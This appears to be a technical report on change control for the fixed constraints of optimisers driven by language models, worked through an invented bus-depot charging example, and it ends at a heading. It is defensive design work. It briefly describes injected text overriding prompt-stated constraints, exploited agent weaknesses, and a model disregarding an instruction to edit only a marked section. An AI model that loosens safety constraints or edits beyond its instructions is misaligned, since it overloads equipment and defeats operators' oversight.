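# Change control for the fixed constraints of optimisers driven by language models

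## How fixed constraints work in an optimiser driven by a language model

An optimiser is a computer program that searches a set of possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated measure, such as profit or delay. Utilities use optimisers to decide which power stations run, and airlines use them to roster crews. Someone first has to write each problem as mathematics, which has long been specialist work. Researchers have recently handed much of this work to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A manager types a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a formula, and the optimiser finds the plan that maximises the formula.

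A language model can misread a request, and even a correctly read request can be dangerous to carry out. Designers therefore set some limits that don't depend on the request. A *fixed constraint*, also called an invariant, is a condition that the optimiser must satisfy whatever objective the language model extracted. The *constraint set* is all the fixed constraints in force at one time, released together under one version. Change control, a term from engineering, means the rules for who may propose, test, approve and record changes to this set.

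### A depot with four limits

Take an invented bus depot. Each hour it chooses how much power to send to its fast chargers (x) and its slow chargers (y), both in kilowatts and both at least 0. It has four fixed constraints:

| Name | Limit | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | x + y ≤ 800 | transformer |
| B | x ≤ 500 | fast chargers |
| C | y ≤ 600 | slow chargers |
| D | x + 2y ≤ 1600 | cable heating |

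The manager asks how to make the most profit in an hour. Fast charging earns 3 pence per kilowatt-hour and slow charging earns 2, so the model extracts "maximise 3x + 2y", in pence an hour. The best plan is x = 500, y = 300, with value 2100. No plan can earn more, because 3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x, A limits x + y to 800, and B limits x to 500, so the profit is at most 2 × 800 + 500 = 2100.

The formula 3x + 2y is the *objective*, the quantity that the optimiser maximises or minimises. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet, and the *feasible set* is all plans that satisfy every constraint. Here the feasible set is the pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (500, 0), (500, 300), (200, 600) and (0, 600). *SemOPT* (2026) uses the standard notation, "minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0", where x now stands for all the decision variables. In that form, constraint A is x + y − 800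 ≤ 0.

A and B are *binding*, meaning that the best plan meets them exactly. D currently excludes nothing, because A and C together already keep x + 2y to at most 1400. D would start to matter if somebody raised A's limit above 1000.

All of these are hard constraints, so a plan that breaks one is not allowed. A soft constraint can be broken, but the objective includes a penalty for doing so. Suppose the depot made A soft, with a penalty of 1 penny an hour for each kilowatt over 800. An extra kilowatt of slow charging would then earn 2 pence and incur a penalty of 1 penny, so the optimiser would overload the transformer until it reached the limit set by D, at y = 550 and a total load of 1050 kW. Fixed constraints therefore have to be hard.

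Real systems mix hard and soft constraints. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes EVAgent, a charging scheduler similar to the depot's. Its site limit of 50 kW is hard. The requirement to deliver all the energy drivers asked for is soft, but carries a penalty of a million dollars per undelivered kilowatt-hour. Over 20 days of charging records from a Californian site, the solver's schedules had an average peak load of 47.35 kW and left an average of 27.82 kWh a day undelivered. When GPT-4o wrote the schedules without a solver, the average peak was 76.90 kW.

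### From text to plan

The pipeline begins with text, which includes the manager's request and may also include timetables, tariff notices and maintenance tickets, some of them from people with no authority over the depot.

The model then extracts the objective and any task constraints, which apply only to this request, such as "keep at least 100 kW on the slow chargers tonight" (y ≥ 100). *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of extraction. It requires the model to return the objective as an expression, such as 3*x1 + 2*x2, and the constraints as separate inequalities, each with one comparison.

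Next, ordinary code, which runs the same way whatever the model wrote, adds the fixed constraints. Let F be the plans that satisfy the constraint set and T the plans that satisfy the task constraints. The solver searches only the overlap of F and T, so a mistaken or malicious objective can lead to a poor plan, or to no plan, but never to one outside F. This guarantee holds only if x and y mean the same thing in the model's formula as in the constraint set. If the model switches to megawatts, for example, A permits 800 megawatts. Designers therefore need a *quantity map*, a table that says which solver variables stand for which physical or financial quantities, and the model must not be able to edit it.

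Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this division of labour in *SafeRun*, using training plans for runners. They put the safety rules in a solver, including one that allowed at most two high-intensity sessions a week and never on consecutive days. The model could only call preset functions, such as one that sets the type of run for a given day. Across five models and 400 pairings of a request with a runner, every plan obeyed the rules. The average was 79.1% when the rules were in the prompt instead, and 97.6% when the model could write its own planning code. The solver enforces the same rules that the scoring checks, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The test also had no conflicting requests, because Chen and colleagues kept only those with a safe answer. GPT-5 reached 99.8% from the prompt alone, so the gap may narrow as models improve. But at that rate, an electrical transformer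 that gets a new plan every hour would still get one that breaks the rules about every three weeks.

Working software enforces its constraints unevenly. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. It ranks constraints by what can break them. A constraint that is only stated in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text contradicts it, one that code checks fails only if the check has a bug, and one that the model has no means to break does not fail. The programs enforced 78% of all their constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints at the prompt stage were only requests to the model. The researchers tried to exploit 60 of the weaknesses they found and succeeded with 38, all of which a small code fix stopped. Many of these programs are coding or research assistants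 rather than optimisers, but the fix carries over well because it moves a condition from the prompt into code.

The solver then returns a plan or reports that the problem is *infeasible*, meaning that no plan satisfies all constraints. A status of "optimal" applies only to the problem the solver received. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), 458 programs written by five specially trained models ended with this status, and 166 of them (36.2%) had the wrong answer.

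Last, a separate program checks the plan before any equipment acts on it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents such a program for power-grid commands. The program calculates the power flows that a proposed action would cause. If the action would break any limits, the program sends no command, lists those limits and alerts a human operator or a separately certified controller. Rafy tested it in simulation on a standard 14-node network, with a random generator standing in for a manipulated language model. The generator proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, and the program blocked them all. As Rafy says, this result confirms only that the program applies its own limits correctly, because the test used the same network model to label actions as unsafe and to check them.

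The solver needs the fixed constraints even if a gate checks its output. Without A, the depot's optimiser would return x = 500, y = 550 every hour, the gate would block it each time, and no bus would charge. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a case for operations research in AI systems, makes a similar argument about power grids. It argues that language models can improve the interface and the explanations, but that explicit optimisation should preserve the invariants because checks after the fact cannot supply them.

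### When the model writes the whole program

In SafeRun the model fills in blanks, but many systems of 2026 let it write the solver program, including the constraints, and revise the program after each run. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two such systems, OptiCycle and OptiState. In OptiCycle the model writes code, runs it, reads the result or error message, and revises the code in the same session, for example by repairing an index or changing a constraint. OptiState adds a written formulation with five parts (sets, parameters, variables, objective, constraints), which the model can also edit as it works. On nine benchmarks with 2,634 problems, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 46.47% accuracy when it wrote each program once, 65.21% with OptiCycle and 67.52% with OptiState. *PEARL* (2026) trains the model to decide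 when to revise variables, objectives or constraints and when to run the solver.

The large gains explain why designers give models the freedom to rewrite the program. But textbook-style benchmarks don't include physical equipment such as a depot's electrical transformer. All their constraints come from the problem text, so the model is right to rewrite any that it got wrong. In a depot's program, the model should be allowed to rewrite some lines but not others.

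Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, come nearer to that situation. They start from an existing program that plans how one spacecraft manoeuvres around another, and ask a model to add a new mission requirement, such as staying within 30 metres of the target for at least 15,000 seconds. When the model received the program, a mathematical description of it and the requirement, it succeeded in 95 to 98 of 100 trials, depending on the requirement. Without the description, it succeeded in at most 5. In the prompt, they tell the model to replace only the text between two markers and add "Do NOT change anything else", but the model returns the full file. The existing constraints therefore depend on the model following a request, the weakest of the three levels in Weng and colleagues' ranking. A trial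 counted as a success if the code ran and the trajectory met the new requirement, so a file that had lost an old constraint could still have passed. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the rest of the file with the original.

Language models sometimes lose constraints when translating a problem for a solver. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) notes that a correct formulation still fails if the code omits a constraint. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, has a category for a shared total that the model drops or replaces with separate limits. At the depot, that would mean keeping B and C but losing A, which would bring back the 1050 kW load. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran model-written solvers on 4,577 puzzle and scheduling instances. In the pairing that gave GPT-5.3-Codex the most correct answers,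 about one in nine returned solutions failed an independent verifier. Prompts that asked for speed sometimes led models to add unverified bounds. Wang and colleagues advise using the model to state variables, constraints and objectives for a trusted solver, and checking any shortcuts it adds.

Stronger models help, but they still need the check. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 180 large planning tasks from research journals, and the best model met the standard on 39% of instances. That standard includes speed and closeness to the best known answer, so the result is weak evidence of how often the models broke constraints. The evaluation checks feasibility with a separate program that the models never see, which is the right pattern for a depot.

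### Why the set cannot stay frozen

Freezing a limit prevents anyone from editing it wrongly, and some limits belong in hardware for that reason. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (2026) describes a charging site where hardware enforces the current limits of each charger and of the station. The hardware does not enforce the transformer limit, the counterpart of A. That limit varies over time, and the control software has to follow it.

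Engineers replace ageing equipment. Legal rules such as grid codes and tariffs change on their own effective dates, and Rojas and colleagues suggest filtering by date when a model retrieves such documents. The old limits may also fail to cover new tasks. If the depot begins selling power from bus batteries back to the grid, x and y must be allowed to go negative, and x + y ≤ 800 then does not limit the power flowing out through the transformer.

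Some limits are wrong from the start. Chen and colleagues took their running rules from one coach's handbook and warn that the rules may need calibration. Rafy found that the gate let through 30.09% of the unsafe actions when the real capacity of the power lines was 20% below the figure in its model, and 5.63% when the load measurements had random errors of up to 20%. Both figures come from a small simulated network with invented line ratings, so the exact rates will not transfer to a depot, but the same mechanism will apply there because a gate checks plans against the limits and measurements it is given.

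Freezing the set at very cautious values does not solve this. With A at 600, the depot's best plan falls to x = 500, y = 100, worth 1700, a loss of 400 pence an hour. Cautious values also do not make up for a constraint that nobody thought to write.

### Five kinds of change

A *tightening* is a change that permits no previously forbidden plan. Adding a constraint is always a tightening. A *loosening* is a change that permits at least one previously forbidden plan, even if it forbids others. If the depot raised A to 900 and lowered B to 400 in the same release, the change would be a loosening, because the plan x = 300, y = 600 would become permitted. *Retirement* removes a fixed constraint permanently. An *override* is a recorded permission to exceed a fixed constraint until a set date.

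| Change | Depot example | Best plan afterwards | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add | new limit y ≤ 250 | x = 500, y = 250 | 2000 |
| Tighten | A from 800 to 700 | x = 500, y = 200 | 1900 |
| Loosen | A from 800 to 900 | x = 500, y = 400 | 2300 |
| Retire | remove D | x = 500, y = 300 | 2100 |
| Override | A at 900 until 6 a.m. on Saturday | x = 500, y = 400 until then | 2300, then 2100 |

A needless tightening costs money from the first hour or makes the problem infeasible, and somebody complains. A mistaken loosening looks like an improvement from the control room, because the value rises by 200 pence and the solver returns "optimal". The final check passes too if it uses the same altered set of constraints. Because A is binding, the very next plan uses the extra room and loads the transformer to 900 kW.

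The solver cannot leave F whatever the objective, but this guarantee does not limit who can change F. The central difficulty of change control is that anyone who can change F can remove its protection without touching the solver or causing a check to fail. This could be an engineer with a deadline, an agent that repairs infeasible problems by relaxing their constraints, or the writer of a document that the model reads, if any of them can reach the limits. The *change path*, meaning every step and system through which a change reaches the constraints in force, therefore needs at least as much protection as the solver.

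A language model can sometimes change a fixed constraint with a single tool call. In EVAgent, the model never writes solver code, and the 50 kW site limit is a hard constraint in the optimisation problem. But the limit is also a parameter of the scheduling tool, `site_cap_kw`, which users can vary through the model to explore what-if questions. This is useful for a planning study. If the same call set the power of real chargers, however, changing one number in it would be enough to loosen the limit. Rojas and colleagues recommend putting tools that change the outside world behind safeguards such as simulation, rule checks or human approval. A tool that can change a limit needs the same safeguards, even if it only returns a schedule.

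## Recording each constraint and numbering the versions

Each fixed constraint should have a written record of where its number came from, what it protects and what would make it wrong. An engineer deciding whether the limit in x + y ≤ 800 may become 900 needs this information, although the solver needs only the inequality. Engineers change the record, and release software produces the solver's code from it.

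### The record for constraint A

The US standards agency NIST has a close model for such a record in SP 800-128, its guidance on changing the settings of federal computer systems. Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2011), in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, divide a system into configuration items, each of which has an unambiguous identifier, an owner, version numbers and a list of the items it depends on. The entry should hold enough information to rebuild the item from scratch. For a constraint, a new engineer should be able to derive the limit again without its author's help. With invented details, the record for A could look like this:

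| Field | Entry for A | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | TX1-LOAD | Two people say "the transformer limit" and mean different limits |
| Formula and units | Total charging power through transformer TX1 ≤ 800 kW | A program reads 800 as megawatts |
| Hazard | Overheated insulation, then fire or loss of supply | Nobody can weigh the risk of a higher limit |
| Source of the number | 1000 kVA rating × 0.85 for heat × 0.95 power factor = 807.5 kW, rounded down | Nobody can tell a physical limit from a guess |
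| Assumptions | Room at most 40 °C; power factor at least 0.95; no other load on TX1; buses only draw power | The number goes out of date and nobody notices |
| Scope | Every charger on TX1, at all hours | New chargers escape the limit |
| Owner | Head of electrical safety | Requests go to whoever is likeliest to agree |
| Author | The engineer who wrote the formula | Reviewers have nobody to ask what it means |
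| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if an assumption fails | An error can stay in force for years |
| Tests | Accept 500 + 300 kW; reject 500 + 301 kW; reject 0.5 + 0.301 MW | A typing error reaches the solver |

People in a hurry most often skip the assumptions, which are hard to reconstruct later. Suppose the depot connects a 60 kW bus washer to TX1. The calculation in the record now gives 807.5 − 60 = 747.5 kW, so the 800 kW limit is too high, but the solver and the final check will both keep using it. Only the recorded assumption "no other load on TX1" connects the washer to constraint A.

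The record must state each constraint as a mathematical formula, even if it also includes a plain description. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a support agent instructed to escalate unresolved problems. One update to the prompt accidentally deletes the instruction, and an upgrade of the model changes how it interprets "escalate". AWS recommends version control and regression tests for prompts, which is sensible for the part of the depot's system that reads requests. But a new model cannot reinterpret a limit written as an inequality and enforced by ordinary code.

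Johnson and colleagues' list of dependencies is also worth copying. D's record should name A and C, because D is redundant only while their limits stay low. Anyone who proposes a higher limit for A will then know to check D.

### Physical quantities and the quantity map

The record for A refers to power through a transformer, while the solver's code refers to x and y. This difference matters when a language model may rewrite the program, because one problem can be written correctly in many ways. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026), a system that checks whether two formulations are equivalent, lists several of them. A model can rename the variables, replace the outputs of two factories with their sum and difference, or count costs in cents instead of dollars. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026), a similar checker, also starts from the fact that generated programs name and order their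 variables differently.

Such rewrites are harmless until some other piece of code relies on the old names. Suppose the depot's software still adds the line "x + y ≤ 800" to whatever the model wrote:

| What the model does | What the line now limits |
| --- | --- |
| Renames the variables p and q | Two unused variables called x and y |
| Splits fast charging into x1 and x2, and leaves x at 0 | Slow charging only |
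| Switches to megawatts | Total load, at 800 megawatts |
| Uses x for the total load and y for fast minus slow charging | Twice the fast charging, so slow charging is free of A |

In the last row, x + y equals (fast + slow) + (fast − slow), which is twice the fast charging. The solver satisfies the constraint in all four cases, but the constraint never protects the transformer.

The constraint should therefore apply to physical quantities, and ordinary code should use the quantity map to translate them into solver variables. If z is the list of solver variables and Q(z) is the physical quantities that the map derives from it, the solver may return z only if Q(z) satisfies the constraint set. The depot's map has two rows, one defining x as the total power of fast chargers F1 to F10 and the other defining y as the total power of slow chargers S1 to S30, both in kilowatts. If the model splits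 x, it must define x1 and x2 as parts of x, and the software should reject any program that sends a charger a command from a variable outside the map.

The map needs versions for the same reason the constraints do. Suppose the depot installs two more fast chargers, F11 and F12, which draw 50 kW each by default, and nobody updates the map. The solver keeps x + y at 800 kW, but the transformer carries 900 kW, even though nobody has changed a constraint.

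In SOVER, a language model proposes the map between the two formulations' variables, and a theorem prover then checks whether both formulations permit the same plans and rank them in the same order. SOVER correctly judged 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear benchmark problems. Checking the permitted plans matters because comparing only the best plans can miss a lost constraint. Without C, for example, the depot's best plan is still x = 500, y = 300, but a request to maximise slow charging would put 800 kW on chargers with a limit of 600 kW.

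The proof holds only under the proposed map between the two sets of variables. If the model works in megawatts but maps p to x and q to y without converting the units, the prover compares p + q ≤ 800 with x + y ≤ 800 and correctly finds them equivalent under that map. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal call the mapping step the bottleneck of their system, and their only error in 150 nonlinear pairs came from an incomplete map. Testing the map on one solved case is an even weaker check. *FLARE* (2026), which also verifies reformulations, distinguishes a test of one instance from a proof about the whole formulation. A person should therefore write the depot's map, and the owner of each affected constraint should approve it.

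The best place for a second check is where commands leave the system. Each command there consists only of a charger's address and a number of kilowatts, so the check still works if a model renames a variable. The gate adds up the kilowatts for all chargers on TX1 and compares the sum with 800. The list of addresses belongs in the quantity map, because it also becomes wrong when the depot installs F11.

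### Version numbers

Each release of the constraint set gets a three-part version number, as software releases often do. The first part increases when any constraint is loosened, the second when one is tightened, and the third when only the wording changes. When one part increases, those to its right reset to 0.

| Version | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0.0 | First release, with A at 800 |
| 1.0.1 | Clearer description of A's hazard |
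| 1.1.0 | A from 800 to 700 |
| 2.0.0 | A from 700 to 750 |
| 3.0.0 | Override: A at 900 until 6 a.m. on Saturday |
| 3.1.0 | Override ends, A back to 750 |

A rise in the first number means that the optimiser is now allowed to do something it could not do before. Zhu and Xu's classification of pairs of programs fits this scheme. The new feasible set can be equal to the old one, strictly larger, strictly smaller, or incomparable, meaning that each set permits something the other forbids. The first number rises when the new set is larger or incomparable.

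Their checker could determine the relation between the feasible sets for only 114 of the 277 programs by GPT-5.4 whose variables it could match to a reference. An undecided change should raise the first number too, because nobody has shown that it is safe to treat it as anything else. The release software should work out the number from the test for loosening, since an engineer in a hurry may mistakenly believe that a change only affects wording. The third number may rise alone only if the file of formulas, limits and scopes stays identical to the last character.

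Every retirement should raise the first number, even if the constraint was excluding nothing at the time, because a later change to another constraint could make the retired one matter. If the depot removed D today, no forbidden plan would become permitted, so the definitions would count the change as a tightening. But if the next release then raised A to 1100, the optimiser could use the plan x = 500, y = 600, which D would have forbidden because x + 2y is 1700.

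Changes to the quantity map follow the same scheme and are classified by their effect on which physical plans are allowed. Adding F11 and F12 to x tightens the constraint, because their power now counts towards the limit. Removing a charger from x while it still draws power loosens the constraint.

### Fixing the exact files for each run

Somebody could edit a file without changing its version number. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that checks requests against written rules. Its *Decision Logs* explains that, for each decision, the program can log an identifier, the input, the result, the time and the revision of the rule bundle it used. The revision helps trace a decision to its rules, but it is a text string that the program expects from the service supplying the bundle, so it does not by itself prove what the rules were.

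A *content hash* closes this gap. It is a short code that a program calculates from every character of a file. Changing the 800 to 900 gives a completely different code, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same code. At the depot, the steps would be:

1. The release software calculates one hash each for the constraint set, the quantity map, and the solver program with its settings, and adds all three to a list of approved releases.
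2. Before each run, ordinary code recalculates the hashes from the files it is about to use. If they don't match an approved release, the run stops.
3. The code stores the hashes and version numbers with the plan, next to the objective and task constraints that the model extracted.
4. The gate compares the plan's hashes for the constraint set and the map with those of its own copies, and rejects the plan if they differ.

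The fourth step detects a release that has reached the solver but not the gate. The hashes do not show who approved the files, so signatures are needed for that.

The solver's release belongs on the list because a problem can have several best plans. If a manager asks for as much charging as possible, the plans (x = 500, y = 300) and (x = 200, y = 600) both deliver 800 kW, and two releases of the same solver may choose different ones. An investigator who wants to reproduce an earlier plan needs the release that produced it. Zhu and Xu store hashes of their source files and the identifier of the variable map for a similar purpose, and can repeat a check without calling the language model again.

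### What NIST asks of a configuration change

Johnson and colleagues set out nine steps for a change. Somebody requests the change, and the organisation records the request, decides whether the change needs control, analyses its effect on security, tests it, approves it, implements it, verifies the result and closes the request. The third step lets an organisation exempt some changes or approve them in advance. At the depot, this could apply to changes of wording.

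When an emergency leaves no time for the full process, the board that approves changes must still review the change as soon as is practical. The guide also puts test tools under configuration control, because a faulty tool can pass a bad setting. The depot should do the same with the software that assigns version numbers.

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, requires much of this. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, reproduces the catalogue as of May 2026. An organisation must keep a documented baseline, analyse each change before making it, restrict who can make changes, and retain records for a period it chooses. Further controls require it to test, validate and document a change before finalising it, check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work, and keep earlier versions so it can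 return to them.

These documents concern computer security, but their steps apply to a depot with little adaptation. The main gap is that the change-control requirement sets the same review whether a change permits more or less, although a separate control requires the most restrictive settings that operations allow. The first version number distinguishes the two kinds of change.

NIST has not finished its guidance on securing AI agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes a planned series that adapts SP 800-53 to AI. The volume on agents comes last, and the whole series is due to be final in 2027. In October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still described the agent overlays as proposed.

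### Log-only mode before enforcement

Operators can test a new constraint on live traffic without disrupting it. Gatekeeper applies Open Policy Agent's rules to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. According to Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations*, each constraint has one of three settings. Under `deny`, the default, Gatekeeper blocks a request that breaks the constraint. Under `warn`, it lets the request through and immediately displays a warning, and under `dryrun` it only reports the violation. One constraint can have different settings in different places. Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* describes a trial in which a new constraint blocks violations in tests before deployment but only warns on the live system.

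Suppose the depot wants to add y ≤ 250. In log-only mode, the old set stays in force and the software logs every plan that would break the new limit. With the usual objective, it would log one every hour, because the best plan has y = 300. This warning is useful, but it doesn't show which plan the solver would choose under the new limit. Gatekeeper's users rarely need that information, because Gatekeeper checks requests that other people write, whereas a solver will look for a different plan once the limit changes. So the depot should also run a second copy of the solver with the new set, without sending its commands to the chargers. This copy would show the lost profit, and also that a task constraint such as y ≥ 400 makes the problem infeasible.

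A log of violations can't show whether it is safe to loosen a limit. Every plan that keeps the load within 800 kW also keeps it within 900 kW, so the log will stay empty throughout the trial, whether or not the transformer can carry 900 kW. An approver could easily mistake a month of empty logs for evidence of safety. The second solver shows which plans the optimiser would choose under the looser limit, and an engineer can then check those plans against the transformer's temperature limits.

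A constraint in log-only mode doesn't block any plans, so it should not count as part of the constraint set until enforcement begins. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends moving from `deny` to `warn` or `dryrun` when testing new constraints or during migrations such as platform upgrades. If the constraint was already in force, this switch loosens it by permitting plans that it used to forbid, so the depot should treat the switch as an override with an end date.

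### Returning to an older version

Restoring an earlier version of the fixed constraints can remove a protection, although engineers usually respond to a troublesome software release by restoring the previous one first and investigating later. Suppose version 1.1.0 lowered A from 800 to 700 kW after an inspection found worn insulation, and the problem becomes infeasible on a busy night. Restoring 1.0.0 would permit loads between 700 and 800 kW again, so the restored constraints should be released as 2.0.0, with the approval that any loosening needs. The file of formulas will have the same hash as in 1.0.0, which proves only that the limits match that version. They may no longer be right, because the people who approved 1.0.0 had not seen the inspection report.

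Restoring an old quantity map can have the same effect even if no limit changes. A map made before F11 and F12 were installed leaves their 100 kW out of the total.

If the newer release only loosened the set, going back is a tightening, and software can do it automatically as long as the map stays current. A mixed release is harder to reverse. In the earlier example, one release raised A to 900 and lowered B to 400. Going back permits x = 500, y = 300, which the new B forbids. The release and its reversal are both loosenings, so neither version is a safe fallback from the other.

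The depot can instead enforce both versions at once, with A at 800 and B at 400. This permits only plans that both versions permit, so switching to it from either version is a tightening. The best plan is x = 400, y = 400, worth 2000 pence an hour. Release software can prepare a fallback set like this in advance for every mixed release, and should check that at least one workable plan satisfies it.

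## Testing whether a change tightens or loosens the set

Release software needs to test whether a change loosens the set, because the first version number depends on the result. Comparing formulas by eye or trying out a few plans is unreliable.

Suppose an engineer at the depot proposes replacing constraint A, x + y ≤ 800, with 2x + y ≤ 1300. She argues that fast chargers distort the current and heat the transformer more than slow ones, so each kilowatt they draw should count double. The usual plan (x = 500, y = 300) still meets the limit exactly. The tests in A's record also give the same results, since the new formula accepts 500 + 300 kW and rejects 500 + 301 kW. But it also permits x = 350, y = 600, which loads the transformer with 950 kW. By the calculation in the record, that is the transformer's full rating at a power factor of 0.95, with no allowance for heat.

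### Maximising each old constraint

A constraint is *linear* if its left side only adds up variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. All four of the depot's constraints are linear, and for such sets an ordinary solver can cover every plan at once:

1. Write each old constraint as a left side and a limit. Include the bounds x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, written as −x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0.
2. For each one, find the largest value that its left side reaches anywhere in the new feasible set.
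3. If any of these maxima exceeds the old limit, the change is a loosening.

Let the old constraints be aᵢ · p ≤ bᵢ, where p is a plan, and let N be the new feasible set. The change permits no plan that the old constraints ruled out exactly when max {aᵢ · p : p in N} ≤ bᵢ for every i.

The test finds every loosening, because any newly permitted plan must break at least one old constraint, putting that constraint's left side above its limit. It also gives no false alarms, because the old set forbade any plan that reaches a maximum above the limit.

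With the engineer's formula in place of A, the feasible set has its corners at (0, 0), (500, 0), (500, 300), (350, 600) and (0, 600). A linear expression always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the results are easy to check by hand:

| Old constraint | Maximum over the new set | Reached at | Old limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: x + y | 950 | (350, 600) | 800 |
| B: x | 500 | (500, 0) | 500 |
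| C: y | 600 | (0, 600) | 600 |
| D: x + 2y | 1550 | (350, 600) | 1600 |

Only constraint A fails, by 150 kW. B, C and D could not have failed because the new set still includes them, so the software only has to test old constraints that a proposal alters or removes. In the next hour, the optimiser would choose the newly allowed plan (350, 600), because it earns 2250 pence and the usual plan earns 2100.

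A short calculation confirms the maximum without a solver: x + y = ½(2x + y) + ½y ≤ ½ × 1300 + ½ × 600 = 950. Solvers return the two multipliers of ½ along with the answer, so a small separate program can check each result by arithmetic.

The reverse test shows whether the change also forbids anything. It maximises the left side of each new constraint over the old feasible set. Here 2x + y = (x + y) + x ≤ 800 + 500 = 1300, which is the new limit, so every plan that the old set permitted is still permitted. The engineer meant to make the rule more cautious but made it strictly looser. Counting x twice would tighten the set only if the limit were 1000 or less. The total could then reach at most ½ × 1000 + ½ × 600 = 800 kW, but the usual plan would no longer be permitted.

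If the solver replies "unbounded", the new set has no limit in that direction, so the change loosens the set. This would happen if the depot let x go negative, to sell power from bus batteries, without limiting the sale. If the solver replies "infeasible", the new set is empty, so the change is formally a tightening but useless as a release. Solvers also round their results, so the software should ignore an excess of a few millionths of a kilowatt.

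### Four possible results

Running the test in both directions shows which of Zhu and Xu's four relations holds between the old and new sets. Other fields have their own names for these relations. A feature model lists the options of a configurable product, such as a car or a program, and the combinations that customers may choose. In 2009 Thüm, Batory and Kästner classified edits to such models by their effect on the set of possible products. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a comparison tool with equivalent classes for Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may access what.

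| New set compared with the old | Feature models | Cedar | Depot example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permits the same plans | Refactoring | Equivalent | Write A as 2x + 2y ≤ 1600 |
| Permits fewer | Specialisation | Less permissive | A from 800 to 700 |
| Permits more | Generalisation | More permissive | Replace A with 2x + y ≤ 1300 |
| Each permits something the other forbids | Arbitrary edit | Incomparable | A to 900 and B to 400 |

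The last two rows are both loosenings, and the distinction between them matters mainly for going back to the older version.

People who edit rules often misjudge which row their edit belongs in. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing service with one long rule that lets owners view and comment on their own photos and lets everyone do so with public image files. A developer splits the rule into three shorter ones for readability, including one that blocks access to private files. The tool classifies the three rules as less permissive than the original, although they look equivalent. A blocking rule in Cedar overrides any permission, so owners can no longer open their own private photos.

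The test results for two successive releases don't always determine the result for both together. In the depot's version history, A went from 800 to 700 and then to 750. The second step loosened the set, but a site that moves straight from 800 to 750 gets a tighter one. The software should therefore compare the version a site is running with the version it is about to install.

### Logic solvers for rules

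A maximum is not much use for constraints that are rules with conditions, such as "no fast charging while the transformer room is above 40 °C". A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, text and other data, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To test for a loosening, the software uses the solver to look for a case that satisfies the new rules and breaks at least one of the old ones. If the new version of the temperature rule adds "unless the fan is running", the solver can return a case with the room at 41 °C, the fan on and x = 100. If no such case exists, the change is not a loosening.

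An SMT solver can also compare the engineer's formula with A, but it may return any plan that only the new set permits. For example, it might return x = 401 and y = 400, which puts 801 kW on the transformer and makes the loosening look trivial. For numerical limits, the maximum is more useful because it shows the owner how bad the worst new plan is.

In practice, this method has been used most in access control. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that translates two sets of rules into a formula that is true when one set allows a request and the other doesn't. The designers deliberately left out language features that could stop a solver from reaching an answer, such as general loops. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the questions they tried. A depot can likewise write its fixed constraints in a small language, for instance linear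 inequalities with simple conditions, so that the test always finishes.

The translation can contain mistakes, so the solver may correctly solve the wrong problem. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) provides machine-checked proofs that Cedar's analyses find every difference of the kind they look for and report only real ones. The proofs exposed subtle bugs during development, some of them in how the translation handled errors. The depot probably doesn't have the resources for such proofs, but it can check individual answers. If the solver returns a plan, a program can substitute it into both sets of constraints. If a linear test finds no loosening, the program can verify the multipliers.

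AWS also sells a comparison for the rules that control access to its cloud. In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, an existing rule lets people start and stop only the virtual machines that list them as owner. The new version keeps the permission but drops the ownership condition, so the check returns "FAIL". A person comparing the two texts could miss that the new version allows more, because it is shorter and names no new action.

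The check can also run automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. AWS then compares the proposal with a fixed reference policy, which defines the most any version may allow, and posts the result as a comment for whoever decides on the change. The depot could use a reference set with x + y ≤ 950, which no release may exceed, whoever approves it. Without one, A could rise by 20 kW at a time, with each step looking too small to worry about. The depot would still need the comparison with the previous version, because the engineer's formula reaches exactly 950 kW and would pass the reference check.

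AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the comparison as an optional step when someone edits a policy in the web console. At the depot it should be compulsory, because a person who is sure that a change is harmless will skip an optional check.

### Progent: automatic narrowing, approved expansion

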